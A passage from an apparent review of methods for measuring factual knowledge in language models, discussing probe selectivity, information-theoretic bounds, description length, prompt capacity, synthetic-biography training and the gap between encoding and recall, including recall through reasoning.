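Requiring justification comes closer to requiring storage if the justification must be training text that states the fact, which is one of the forms Fierro and colleagues suggest. A guess based on a name would then not count as knowledge unless such a text existed. Even then, the model might still have answered from the name. The virtue account excludes such guesses because it requires the model to reach the right answer for the right reason and not by accident. Fierro and colleagues consider how to test for this an open question, but one of their suggestions is to look inside the model for a difference between recalling a fact and guessing it.

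## Whether a stronger probe gives a better estimate

Researchers studying what language models learn about grammar had much the same disagreement before those studying factual prompts did. Grammar probes are classifiers that predict a word's grammatical label, such as "noun" or "verb", from its *representation*, the vector that a model computes for the word in its sentence. A more powerful classifier usually predicts the labels more accurately. This may be because it extracts more of what the representation contains, or because it learns more of the task from its own training examples.

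### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might be a preposition in every sentence. A probe can get these labels right only by memorizing which word has which label. Hewitt and Liang call this a *control task* and compare it with the real one:

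selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real labels and 21.6 points higher on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the small gain on the real labels may come from the probe's capacity, and recommend probes that are accurate and selective.

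Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 versus 96.6 percent), but its selectivity was lower on the first (26.0 versus 31.4 points). Many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe can do well by recognizing the word, which they suspect is easier on the first layer.

Random labels are harder to use as a control for factual probes than for probes that label words. Words recur in the training and test sentences, so a memorized label helps in the test, but the subjects in a factual test are mostly new. If a researcher gave every product a random manufacturer, a probe could learn only how common each manufacturer was. This control would not detect a probe that learns to answer "Chevrolet" whenever that word is in the product's name, because random answers remove the link between product names and manufacturers.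 Zhong and colleagues modelled a control on Hewitt and Liang's, but for this reason they randomized the token vectors instead of the answers, which preserves most of that link.

Accuracy on random labels also depends on the representation, not only on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a prompt-based probe that got 74.48 percent of random part-of-speech labels right, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real labels. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it was the least selective probe in the comparison, which contradicted the paper's other results. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can account for success on random labels. A representation that makes each word easy to identify also makes its label easier to memorize.

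Researchers still use control tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, presents them as a baseline for probes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them to test for a particular shortcut. Its probes predict whether an internal state from a model's written reasoning will help the model answer directly. States from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could predict this partly from position. One control therefore gives all states at the same position the same random label, which a probe can predict only by detecting the position. A control for factual probes could likewise preserve a suspected shortcut, such as the link between names and answers, and remove everything else.

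### The argument for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that researchers should always choose the probe that performs best, however complex it is. They define the aim of probing as estimating *mutual information*, which is how much the representation reduces uncertainty about the label:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

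T is the label and R is the representation. H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the representation, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Both are measured in bits, so H(T) is 3 bits when there are eight equally likely labels.

Nobody can calculate H(T | R) directly, because it depends on the true probabilities. A researcher can instead train a probe q that gives each label a probability, and measure its cross-entropy on held-out examples:

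H_q(T | R) = − average of log₂ (probability that q gives the right label)

If the probe's probabilities differ from the true ones, its cross-entropy exceeds the true uncertainty by the KL divergence between them. That divergence is never negative, so:

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

Suppose a classifier predicts people's birthplaces from a model's representations, and the eight possible cities are equally common. If it always gives the right city a probability of 0.5, its cross-entropy is 1 bit, and the representations carry at least 2 bits about the birthplace. A better classifier that always gives the right city a probability of 0.8 has a cross-entropy of 0.32 bits and raises the bound to 2.68 bits. No classifier can raise the bound above the true amount of information, so the one with the lowest cross-entropy gives the tightest bound.

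The inequality holds exactly for averages over the true distribution of labels and representations. In practice, researchers need enough test examples from that distribution to estimate the average reliably, and those examples must not have influenced the probe. For Marathi, one of the eleven languages Pimentel and colleagues studied, the test set had only 412 words. Researchers must also estimate H(T) from data. The bound applies to cross-entropy, whereas LAMA's precision at one doesn't take into account the probability the model assigned to its answer. A probe can be right most of the time and still have a very high cross-entropy if it assigns nearly all the probability to a wrong answer in the remaining cases.

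Pimentel and colleagues argue that a probe can predict labels only from information in the representation. They conclude that Hewitt and Liang posed a false choice between a representation that encodes grammar and a probe that has learned the task. They also object that selectivity penalizes memorization, an important part of knowing a language. The ideal probe for a control task needs no trained weights. It looks up each word's label in the training data and gives the most common label to words that don't appear there.

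Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the distinction by rearranging the same terms:

cross-entropy = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL divergence

A probe's cross-entropy is the uncertainty about the label that remains given the representation, plus a divergence that measures how poorly the probe fits. An informative representation lowers the first term and a well-fitted probe lowers the second, but a good fit can't make up for missing information because the divergence is never below zero. The distinction matters more when a researcher compares two representations, since the one with the higher cross-entropy may contain less information or may have a probe that fits less well.

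### Information that pretraining did not add

Both sides can be right because they measure different things. The inequality limits how much information the whole representation carries about the label, including information already in the input. Hewitt and Liang want to know how much of a probe's success depends on what the model learned.

Pimentel and colleagues assume that BERT never produces exactly the same vector for two different words in context. If so, one could in principle reconstruct the sentence from its representations, which would therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. They conclude that probing with perfect probes would reveal something about the language but nothing about the representations.

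Later work proves similar results for models that predict the next word. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) concludes that different prompts produce different internal states. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) summarizes the proof, which includes models with random weights, for which the result holds with probability one. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that the states determine the input, and that the difficulty is computing it efficiently.

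A random network's representation of "Dante" therefore still identifies the name. If each name in a test belongs to one person with one birthplace, the name determines the answer. In the example with eight cities, the random network's representations carry the full 3 bits about birthplace, as a pretrained model's do. The mutual information is the same whether pretraining stored every birthplace or none, so a lower bound on it is not a lower bound on how many facts the model stored.

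An extreme case is a classifier with a built-in copy of Wikidata that reads the name from the representation and looks up the birthplace. Its cross-entropy on held-out people is close to zero, and the resulting bound of almost 3 bits is valid, but every birthplace came from the classifier. Training on 800 example facts couldn't produce such a classifier. It could produce one that recognizes a Chevrolet by its name, which would also tighten the bound without using a fact stored in the language model.

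When the probe is a prompt, the prompt and the model's weights together turn the subject's name into probabilities for the answers, so the inequality bounds how much information the name carries about the answer. A low cross-entropy on held-out facts shows that the prompt and the weights together contain useful facts or patterns, but not how much each contributed. A stronger probe may therefore be eliciting more stored facts, guessing better, or both.

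### Subtracting a baseline

Pimentel and colleagues also wanted a baseline, so they introduced *control functions*, which remove information from a representation. Their main ones replace BERT's vector for a word in its sentence with a vector for the word alone. They call the difference in information the *gain*:

gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R))

Here c(R) is the representation after the control function. Processing a representation can't add information to it, so the true gain is never negative. To estimate it, they train a separate probe on each version and subtract the cross-entropies:

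estimated gain = H_q(T | c(R)) − H_q(T | R)

These are some of their results for parts of speech, using pretrained word vectors called fastText as the baseline:

| Language | H(T) (bits) | Cross-entropy with BERT (bits) | Cross-entropy with word vectors (bits) | Estimated gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Finnish | 3.17 | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.06 |
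| Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 |

The estimate was negative in six of the eleven languages, although the true gain can't be. In Turkish, BERT's vectors carry at least 2.67 bits about the part of speech and the word vectors carry at least 2.80. Both statements can be true, but subtracting one lower bound from another doesn't give a lower bound. If the true amounts were 3.0 and 2.9 bits, the gain would be 0.1 bits and the estimate of −0.13 would be too low. The exact relationship is:

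true gain = estimated gain + KL divergence of the probe on R − KL divergence of the probe on c(R)

If the probe fits the baseline worse than the full representation, the estimated gain is too high. Training both probes as well as possible reduces the error in each fit, but nobody can measure how much error remains in either. Subtracting the score that an optimized prompt gets on a random network has a similar weakness.

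A random network is also an odd baseline for measuring information. If its representations identify the name as reliably as BERT's do, both carry the same amount of information about the answer, so BERT's true gain over the baseline is zero. Any difference in their scores must then come from how easily a probe can extract the answer.

Zhu and Rudzicz argue that selectivity and gain are nearly equivalent. When both use cross-entropy, the error in each is a difference between two KL divergences, plus a constant for selectivity. They compared the two measures across more than 10,000 probe configurations and reported high agreement, but the rank correlations were only 0.09 to 0.16, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They considered this high because the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of the same measure had similar correlations, from 0.06 to 0.18. Correlations this low suggest that the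 choice of measure can greatly change which probe looks best.

*Conditional probing* (2021) offers an alternative to subtracting two separate estimates of information. It compares a probe that gets the baseline, with zeros in place of the representation, to one that gets both the baseline and the representation. Repeating information from the baseline therefore doesn't raise the representation's score. For facts, the baseline could be the subject's name. But a pretrained representation might still help by indicating that people called Jean are often French, so even this measure would not isolate what the model has stored about a particular Jean.

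### Charging the probe for what it learns

Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that their critics' real concern may be how easily a probe can extract information, and they call for a rigorous definition of ease. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose one way to measure it. They imagine that Alice has a set of representations with their labels, Bob has only the representations, and Alice must send him the labels in as few bits as possible. A good probe shortens the message, because a label to which the probe assigns probability p takes −log₂ p bits. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the message also has to cover what the probe has learned.

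In the *online* version, Alice sends the labels in blocks. She sends the first 0.1 percent as if every label were equally likely, and then both of them train the same probe on that block. Alice uses the probe to encode the next block, they retrain it on everything sent so far, and so on until Bob has all the labels:

description length = (labels in the first block × log₂ of the number of possible labels) − sum over later labels of log₂ (probability from the probe trained on earlier blocks)

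A probe that needs many examples predicts the early blocks badly, which makes the message longer. Another version, the *variational* code, directly counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights. Weights that need little precision take few bits, so a simple rule takes fewer bits to send than a complicated one.

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a larger probe. The lengths below are for the online version, in thousands of bits:

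| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real labels (%) | Accuracy, random labels (%) | Length, real labels | Length, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| First layer | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones, but the random labels had a much longer description. Accuracy was higher on the random labels in eight of ten probe settings, while the real labels had the shorter description in all ten. Description length also distinguishes trained networks from random ones. In a separate experiment on parts of speech, using random weights above the word vectors lowered first-layer accuracy only from 97.8 to 95.7 percent but raised the description length from 192,000 to 294,000 bits.

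Description length also gives a lower bound on mutual information, consistent with Pimentel and colleagues' inequality. On average, a message cannot be shorter than the remaining uncertainty, H(T | R), so the bits saved compared with H(T) cannot exceed the mutual information. This bound is usually looser than the one from the fully trained probe because description length includes the extra bits needed for learning.

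A researcher could measure a factual prompt in the same way by tuning it on more and more facts and adding up the bits needed to encode each answer before the prompt has been tuned on it. Patterns that take many examples to learn would then contribute less to the score. But a prompt could learn from very few examples that "bishop" is a common answer. Voita and Titov mention a comparison with a code that uses only the class prior, which would correct for common answers but not for simple links between names and answers. Stored facts could also need a long description, as capitals may for OptiPrompt if few prompts bring them out. A short description shows that the probe had little to learn, but not that the model stored the answers.

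### How much a prompt can carry

The choice of prompt also has a capacity, which limits how much information tuning can put into it:

| Method | What it chooses for each relation | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|
| LPAQA | One of 40 prompts | log₂ 40 ≈ 5.3 bits |
| AutoPrompt | Five tokens from about 29,000 | 5 × log₂ 29,000 ≈ 74 bits |
| OptiPrompt | Five vectors of 768 numbers | 3,840 trained numbers, or 122,880 bits if each takes 32 bits |

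AutoPrompt's true limit is slightly lower because it bans some tokens. OptiPrompt's limit is only nominal because many tiny changes to its numbers would not change any prediction.

A LAMA relation has 151 possible answers on average, so specifying one takes about 7.2 bits. Specifying the answers to 800 tuning facts would take about 5,800 bits. AutoPrompt's tokens could encode only about ten of these answers, while OptiPrompt's vectors could nominally encode all 800.

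Trained vectors can hold a lot of information in later models. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) trains vectors to make a frozen model reproduce a particular text. Llama-3.2-1B could reproduce 7,168 tokens from 16 vectors, or 448 per vector. *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation* (2026) reports that one vector inserted into a model's internal activity could replace the instructions for nine tasks without a measurable loss of accuracy. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) notes that encoding an arbitrary text is much more demanding than encoding a task instruction. A few vectors could still plausibly hold many rules linking names to answers, but these results don't show that OptiPrompt uses anything close to its full capacity.

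A probe with little capacity can still teach answers, because one piece of information can help with many facts. A single token can carry about 14.8 bits (log₂ 29,000), twice the 7.2 bits needed to point to one of 151 answers. For *position held*, pointing to "bishop" gets about 243 of the 892 test facts right. Supplying those 243 answers separately would take about 1,750 bits, but supplying "bishop" once for all of them takes only 7.2. If one of two candidate prompts already favours "bishop", choosing it takes a single bit.

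This is a problem for using prompt length to measure what a model can already do. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) proposes counting how many trained vectors a model needs to show a given behaviour, and treats a behaviour that needs only one as trivially accessible. That may work for complex behaviour, but one vector could be enough to make a model answer "bishop" for everyone. A single vector can also encode hundreds of tokens of text, so a prompt with few vectors may still contain a lot of information.

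A probe's small capacity is better evidence of elicitation when the correct answers are all different and can't be guessed from the names in the questions. If choosing one of 40 prompt sentences made a model name 50 more capitals correctly, the choice would supply at most 5.3 bits of information. That is too little to specify 50 different cities, so most of the answers would have had to come from the model.

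## Whether current models store facts they fail to recall

A control measures how well a probe does on a model whose stored facts have been removed. The opposite test counts how many facts a probe misses in a model that has certainly learned them. This is hard to do with a model trained on the internet, because nobody knows exactly what it learned. Researchers can avoid this problem by writing the training text themselves.

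### Biographies of invented people

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people, each with a unique name and six details: birth date, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and the employer's city. A program chose the first five independently and at random, so they can't be predicted from a person's name. It then wrote a six-sentence biography of each person, choosing each sentence from about 50 templates. Anya Briar Forger, for example, was born in 1996, grew up in Princeton, studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta Platforms in Menlo Park.

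They trained models similar to GPT-2 from scratch on these biographies alone. They then fine-tuned each model on questions about half of the people, such as "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?", and tested it on questions about the other half. The models had seen the biographies of everyone in the test.

When reading a biography, the models predicted the first token of each detail with more than 99 percent accuracy. After full fine-tuning on questions about half of the people, they also answered almost all of those questions correctly. Yet a model with 124 million parameters correctly answered only 9.7 percent of the questions about the other half. It got about 33 percent of the birth dates right and did much worse on the other details. Some of its remaining correct answers may have been guesses, since many of the employers were in New York. A model more than five times as large,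 which saw every biography 1,350 times, did no better.

Accuracy rose sharply when the training text stated the same facts in several ways:

| Training text for each person | Questions answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| One biography | 9.7 |
| One biography, sentences in random order | 4.4 |
| Five biographies, different wording, same order | 41 |
| Five biographies, same wording, different orders | 70 |
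| Five biographies, different wording and orders | 96.6 |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to predict the details from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. For the model trained on one biography per person, a classifier predicted the employer with only about 2 percent accuracy until just before the employer appeared in the text, where accuracy jumped to nearly 100 percent. For the model trained on five varied biographies per person, accuracy was nearly 100 percent before any of the details appeared. The first model had apparently linked the employer to the preceding details (someone born on this date who studied this subject at MIT works for Meta), while the second had linked it to the name. This also explains why the first model did best on birth dates, which always came straight after the name.

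For the model trained on single biographies, the score of 9.7 percent is a valid but very loose lower bound. The model can supply Anya's employer if the prompt contains the first four sentences of her biography, so in that sense it stores the fact. It fails when the question contains only her name, and even fine-tuning, which can change every weight in the model, did not help. The information came from pretraining and concerns one particular person, although the model reaches it through her other details, which gives some support to the objection that it stores a passage of text and not a fact about Anya.

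How a model is trained on the facts can matter as much as the wording. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the questions about half of the people into pretraining, instead of saving them for fine-tuning, accuracy on the other half reached 86.6 percent with only one biography per person. Including several varied biographies of some people also improved answers about people who had only one. Models built like BERT did worse, and no matter how varied the biographies were, they could answer the questions after fine-tuning only when the answer was a single word or several independent words, such as the parts of a date.

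Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, adapted the same biographies because no fact in their version can be derived from the others, which separates recall from reasoning. They also regard varied text as crucial for knowledge rather than memorization. If models trained on the internet behave the same way, they should have the most trouble recalling facts that few texts state, even when they store those facts.

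### Encoding and recall in 13 models

Calderon and colleagues looked for the same gap in 13 models, including several versions of GPT and Gemini whose training data and weights are not public. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, has ten questions on each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They asked every question eight times with reasoning and eight times without, which produced about 4.5 million answers. In reasoning, which they call "thinking", the model writes intermediate text before it answers.

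One of the facts is that Bobby Paterson was the bassist who helped form the Scottish band Love and Money. The first test of encoding gives the model the opening of the band's Wikipedia article, which names the other three founders and breaks off after "along with bassist". The second gives it the same text but ends by asking who the bassist was. This second test is included because models trained for conversation may continue the text sensibly without stating the fact. The four ordinary questions leave out the article. Two ask who the bassist was, and two ask which band he formed with three former members of Friends Again. The other four questions are multiple-choice versions of these.

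A fact is *directly recalled* if the model passes either test of encoding and answers all four ordinary questions correctly without reasoning. If the model encodes the fact but needs reasoning to pass the four questions, the fact is *recalled with thinking*. If it fails them even with reasoning, the result is a *recall failure*. A fact that the model neither encodes nor can answer is an *encoding failure*, and a separate category covers facts that it doesn't encode but can answer with reasoning.

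These are the results for seven of the models, as percentages of all facts:

| Model | Encoded | Directly recalled | Recalled only with thinking | Recall failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.2 | 73.2 | 12.6 | 11.4 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
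| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

Calderon and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encode 95 to 98 percent of the facts and that recall is now the main obstacle to factual accuracy. Without reasoning, GPT-5 fails to recall about 34 percent of all the facts even though it encodes them. On this evidence, its score on the ordinary questions is a lower bound, far below the share of facts it encodes.

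Part of that gap comes from the scoring rules. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one encoding test, but it counts as known only if the model passes all four questions. A model with a 90 percent chance of passing each question would pass all four only about 66 percent of the time if the results were independent. GPT-5 passes all four for about 65 percent of the facts it encodes. Two of the four questions ask for the same answer as the encoding tests, and GPT-5 passes both of those for 82.9 percent of encoded facts. Counting only those two lowers the share of encoded facts that it misses from about 35 to 17 percent, which is still substantial because GPT-5 has just supplied those facts in another context.

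Calderon and colleagues also argue that scaling improves encoding more than recall. As Gemma 3 grows from 1 to 27 billion parameters, encoding failures fall from 85 to 23 percent of the facts, while recall failures rise from 13 to 32 percent. But the larger model encodes many more facts, so there are more that it could fail to recall. Their figures imply that the share of encoded facts recalled directly rises from about 6 to 47 percent, so scaling this family seems to improve recall too.

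### Rare facts and reversed questions

Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the least visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5 percent of the popular facts and 94.5 percent of the rare ones. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 84.6 percent of the popular ones but only 63.3 percent of the rare ones. They conclude that the main difficulty with rare facts is now recalling them.

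The invented biographies would predict this pattern, although page views only roughly measure how often a fact appears in the training text. The contrast between the two gaps is less clear than it looks, because encoding is so close to 100 percent that its gap could not be large. Rare facts were 11 times as likely as common ones not to be encoded (5.5 versus 0.5 percent). Gemini 3 Pro still fails to recall far more rare facts than it fails to encode, so recall accounts for most of its errors on them.

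Reversed questions ask for the thing that comes first in the Wikipedia text, such as the band instead of its bassist. Models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often fail when asked what B is, a problem known as the reversal curse. GPT-5 recalled 74 percent of its encoded facts when asked in reverse and 82.9 percent in the original direction. With multiple-choice questions, the reverse direction was easier for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have learned the link in both directions but can't always produce the answer.

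The answer options may partly explain the multiple-choice results. In the published example, the reverse question mentions Friends Again, which is also one of its four options, so a model could rule that option out without knowing anything about Bobby Paterson. None of the options for the original question can be ruled out this way. If this difference is common, reversed multiple-choice questions would be easier to guess, and correct answers to them would be weaker evidence of a stored link.

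Rephrasing the questions made little difference. None of 104 statistical tests found a significant effect after correction for the number of tests. Wording may have mattered less here than it did for BERT because both versions were complete, unambiguous questions, unlike "X is [MASK] citizen". Comparing overall success rates can also miss changes that cancel out, such as when a model recalls some facts only with the first wording and others only with the second.

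### Guessing from the context

If a model could guess the missing words from the article, it would seem to encode facts it doesn't store, and some apparent recall failures would be facts it never had. Calderon and colleagues guard against this mainly by choosing answers that are hard to guess. For example, their instruction for selecting answers rules out "South Africa" after "Airlink is based in Johannesburg". Further automated checks kept only 12,031 of 33,709 candidates.

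The guard doesn't exclude every guess. The same instruction lists "tennis player" among its examples of excellent choices, as the completion of a sentence that calls Liam Broady "a British professional". Someone who had never heard of Broady would have only a handful of sports to choose from.

A model can also guess the answer from a context that omits it. When Cao and colleagues added relevant passages to BERT's prompts in 2021, accuracy rose mainly when the passage contained the answer. It also rose when they blanked out the answer, as long as BERT could reconstruct it from the rest of the passage. The WikiProfile tests use similar passages, but with answers chosen to be harder to guess.

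Calderon and colleagues ruled out reasoning during the encoding tests and also tried stricter pass marks. They found that the strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts when more than 99 percent of the gradable answers had to be right. A stricter mark removes answers that are right by chance on a few attempts, but a model can still pass by making the same well-informed guess eight times in a row.

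None of these precautions measures the guessing rate, g, but the published results help to limit its effect. The smallest Gemma model passed the encoding tests for only 14.3 percent of the facts. Provided it does at least as well on stored facts as on unstored ones, its guessing rate can't be higher than that. GPT-5 has learned much more about the world and probably guesses better. Even if it could guess half of the facts it doesn't store, the corrected lower bound would be:

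(0.953 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.906

In that case, guesses would account for at most about 5 of the 34 percentage points between what GPT-5 encodes and what it directly recalls. With a guessing rate of 80 percent, they would account for about 19 points, but that rate seems unlikely because many of the answers are names, dates and numbers. The main conclusion about GPT-5 therefore doesn't depend on perfect safeguards against guessing. The results for the smallest Gemma model are much less certain, because guesses could account for most of the facts it seems to encode but can't recall.

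A direct control would test the model on passages about people and events that cannot have appeared in its training data. The rate at which the model completes them correctly would estimate g.

### Recall through reasoning

Reasoning helps models recall single facts as well as solve problems that take several steps. Most of the questions in WikiProfile need only one fact, and Calderon and colleagues found that models trained to reason could use reasoning to recall 40 to 65 percent of the encoded facts they had failed to recall directly. The gains were largest where direct recall was weakest. For Gemini 3 Pro, reasoning added 20.1 points on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones. For GPT-5, it reduced the gap between the two directions of questioning from 9 points to 2.

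There are three possible explanations for why reasoning helps a model answer factual questions. Reasoning might produce more varied answers, making it more likely that one is right by luck. It might let the model infer the answer from other facts. Or it might help the model recall a fact it already stores.

The models trained to reason became more consistent when they reasoned, whereas more varied answers would have made them less consistent. The Gemma models, which lack this training, became less consistent when told to reason step by step. They were more likely to get at least one of eight answers right but less likely to get nearly all of them right, so more varied answers may explain much of their gain.

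Inference is harder to rule out. Suppose a model doesn't store where Oasis played their first concert, but does store that they formed in Manchester and that a Manchester club called the Boardwalk hosted new bands in the 1990s. It could combine these facts to reach the correct answer without any outside information, even though it had not stored the answer itself.

Reasoning helped little with facts that the models did not encode, which is the best evidence against inference as the main explanation. From the published figures, GPT-5 used reasoning to answer about 64 percent of the encoded facts it had missed, but only about 17 percent of the facts it didn't encode. This second group is a rough control, with only around 100 facts. It is also an imperfect match for the first, since a model that doesn't encode a fact may lack the related facts needed to infer it. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge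 this but still think recall is the simpler explanation for questions that require just one fact.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied why reasoning helps models recall facts. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open-weight model Qwen3-32B on two sets of 1,000 factual questions, with reasoning on and off. Their main measure, *pass@k*, is the chance that at least one of k answers is correct, for k up to 100. Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both question sets, and the gap often widened with more attempts. They take this as evidence that reasoning reveals knowledge that is otherwise practically unreachable.

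Pass@k gives a model many chances to guess, as does the rule that counts a fact if any of 40 prompts succeeds. A higher pass@100 could therefore reflect better recall, a wider range of guesses, or both. Measuring accuracy on a single answer avoids this problem.

In one experiment, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the words "Let me think." repeated to the same length. The model then answered after reading this filler. These are its scores on a single answer:

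| Text before the answer | SimpleQA-Verified (%) | EntityQuestions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6 | 45.7 |
| Filler | 26.2 | 55.4 |
| The model's own reasoning | 27.9 | 56.9 |

The filler contains no facts that could have supplied answers, yet it produced about three-quarters or more of the gain on each set. Some of this could come from switching on the reasoning mode, which the model may have practiced more in training. But writing the phrase only once helped less than repeating it, which suggests that the model uses the extra tokens for additional computation. On SimpleQA-Verified, though, performance improved only up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined.

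The filler never matched real reasoning across the full range of attempts, so Gekhman and colleagues also examined the content of the reasoning. They had a second model extract facts from it and remove statements that gave away the correct answer or the answer Gemini later gave. They then put the remaining facts in the prompt and switched reasoning off. Gemini did considerably better than with filler of similar length, and the facts recovered most of the pass@k gain from reasoning. Gekhman and colleagues call this *factual priming*.

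For example, Gemini wrongly answered "Jitari Malla" when asked for the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning. When given a list of the first nine kings from its own reasoning, it correctly named Birendra. The list doesn't contain the answer, but it makes clear which line of kings the question is about and rules out nine wrong answers. The model produced the list itself, so the correct answer is still evidence of what the model stores. The filter removes only statements that link the answer to the question, so it is a weaker guard than banning the answer. The answer could remain in another fact on the list, where the model might pick it up.

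Priming can also lead to wrong answers when the recalled facts are false. Across SimpleQA-Verified questions, 41.4 percent of answers were right when every fact in the reasoning was correct, compared with 26.4 percent when at least one was false. Part of this gap may arise because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared several attempts at the same question. Reasoning can therefore make a probe miss a stored fact that it would have found without it.

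They then estimated that the model's accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified would rise from 27.9 to 31.3 percent if it kept only reasoning whose facts were all correct. This filtering may improve a product, but it makes knowledge harder to measure because they used web search to check the facts. Information from the web therefore affects which answers count, even though the model wrote all of them itself.

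Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, tested four reasoning models on two sets of trivia and search questions and concluded that, by default, the models do not reason in the way that best helps them recall facts. They compared the usual prompt with one that also told the model to think step by step. This instruction is the same for every question and contains no facts, so it can draw out what a model knows without adding to it. Ma and Hewitt also propose rewarding models in training for correct answers to factual questions. Such training could improve recall, but it could also teach models common answers, as tuning a prompt does.

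### Examples without instructions

Another way to avoid a badly worded question is to replace it with examples. *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs*, by Wu, Khan and colleagues, uses a list of names and answers. For Einstein's year of birth, the input could be "Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein". The model has to infer that each number is a year of birth and continue the list.

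The method needs many examples to make the question clear. Given only "Albert Einstein 1879, Peter Grünberg", a seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 continued with 2007, the year Grünberg won the Nobel Prize. The model may well have been answering a different question correctly. After four correct examples, it gave his year of birth, 1939.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on four open models with facts from T-REx, the same source as the main part of LAMA. When the models wrote freely, the method averaged 61 percent accuracy, compared with 45 percent for hand-written prompts and 32 percent for mined ones. They also had each model choose among 100 possible answers by comparing the probabilities it gave them, so that it could not fail just by answering in the wrong form. The method then scored 78 percent, hand-written prompts 71 percent and mined prompts 50 percent. With errors of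 form ruled out, the method's lead over hand-written prompts fell from 16 points to 7.

They then compared 49 open models on 20,000 facts covering 50 relations. Larger models generally knew more. Models in the same family differed in which facts they knew, even when trained on the same data. Fine-tuning models to follow instructions lowered their scores. The models may have lost facts, or they may have become worse at continuing a bare list.

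The method is arguably reliable because researchers don't have to search for a wording and can use the same input for any model. Wu and colleagues point out that the prompt "X is elected Y" scores better on *position held* than "X has the position of Y", but also hints that the answer is an elected office. They argue that a list with no other words removes such hints and the risk of overfitting.

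But the examples can contain hints of their own. If most of the listed athletes are midfielders, the list reveals the class prior for positions. A list of cars and their makers can show that the maker is usually the first word of the car's name. Fifty examples, each with one of 151 equally likely answers, would carry about 360 bits of information, nearly five times the capacity of an AutoPrompt prompt. One of the largest gains Wu and colleagues report is on athletes' positions, where accuracy rose from 17 percent with hand-written prompts to 43 percent. Favouring the most common answer also greatly improved BERT's scores on this relation.

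Cao and colleagues found in 2021 that putting a completed example, such as "Obama was born in Hawaii", before a question helped BERT mainly by indicating the type of answer. They defined each relation's answer type as the narrowest Wikidata category that covered more than 80 percent of its answers in LAMA. For a relation whose answers included Chicago, the type was "city", because "big city" covered too few of the answers. With examples, BERT became better at choosing something of the right type. But the correct answer's rank among other answers of that type moved up or down at random, so the examples did not help BERT pick the right city.

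These results don't necessarily contradict those of Wu and colleagues, because examples can serve different purposes in different prompts. When Wu and colleagues put examples before a normal sentence about Grünberg's birth, Llama 2 gave the right year even if the years in the examples were wrong. The sentence already specified which fact was needed, so the examples only had to show the form of the answer, much as they did for BERT. In the bare list, wrong years made the model answer 2007 again, presumably because it could no longer infer what the pairs had in common.

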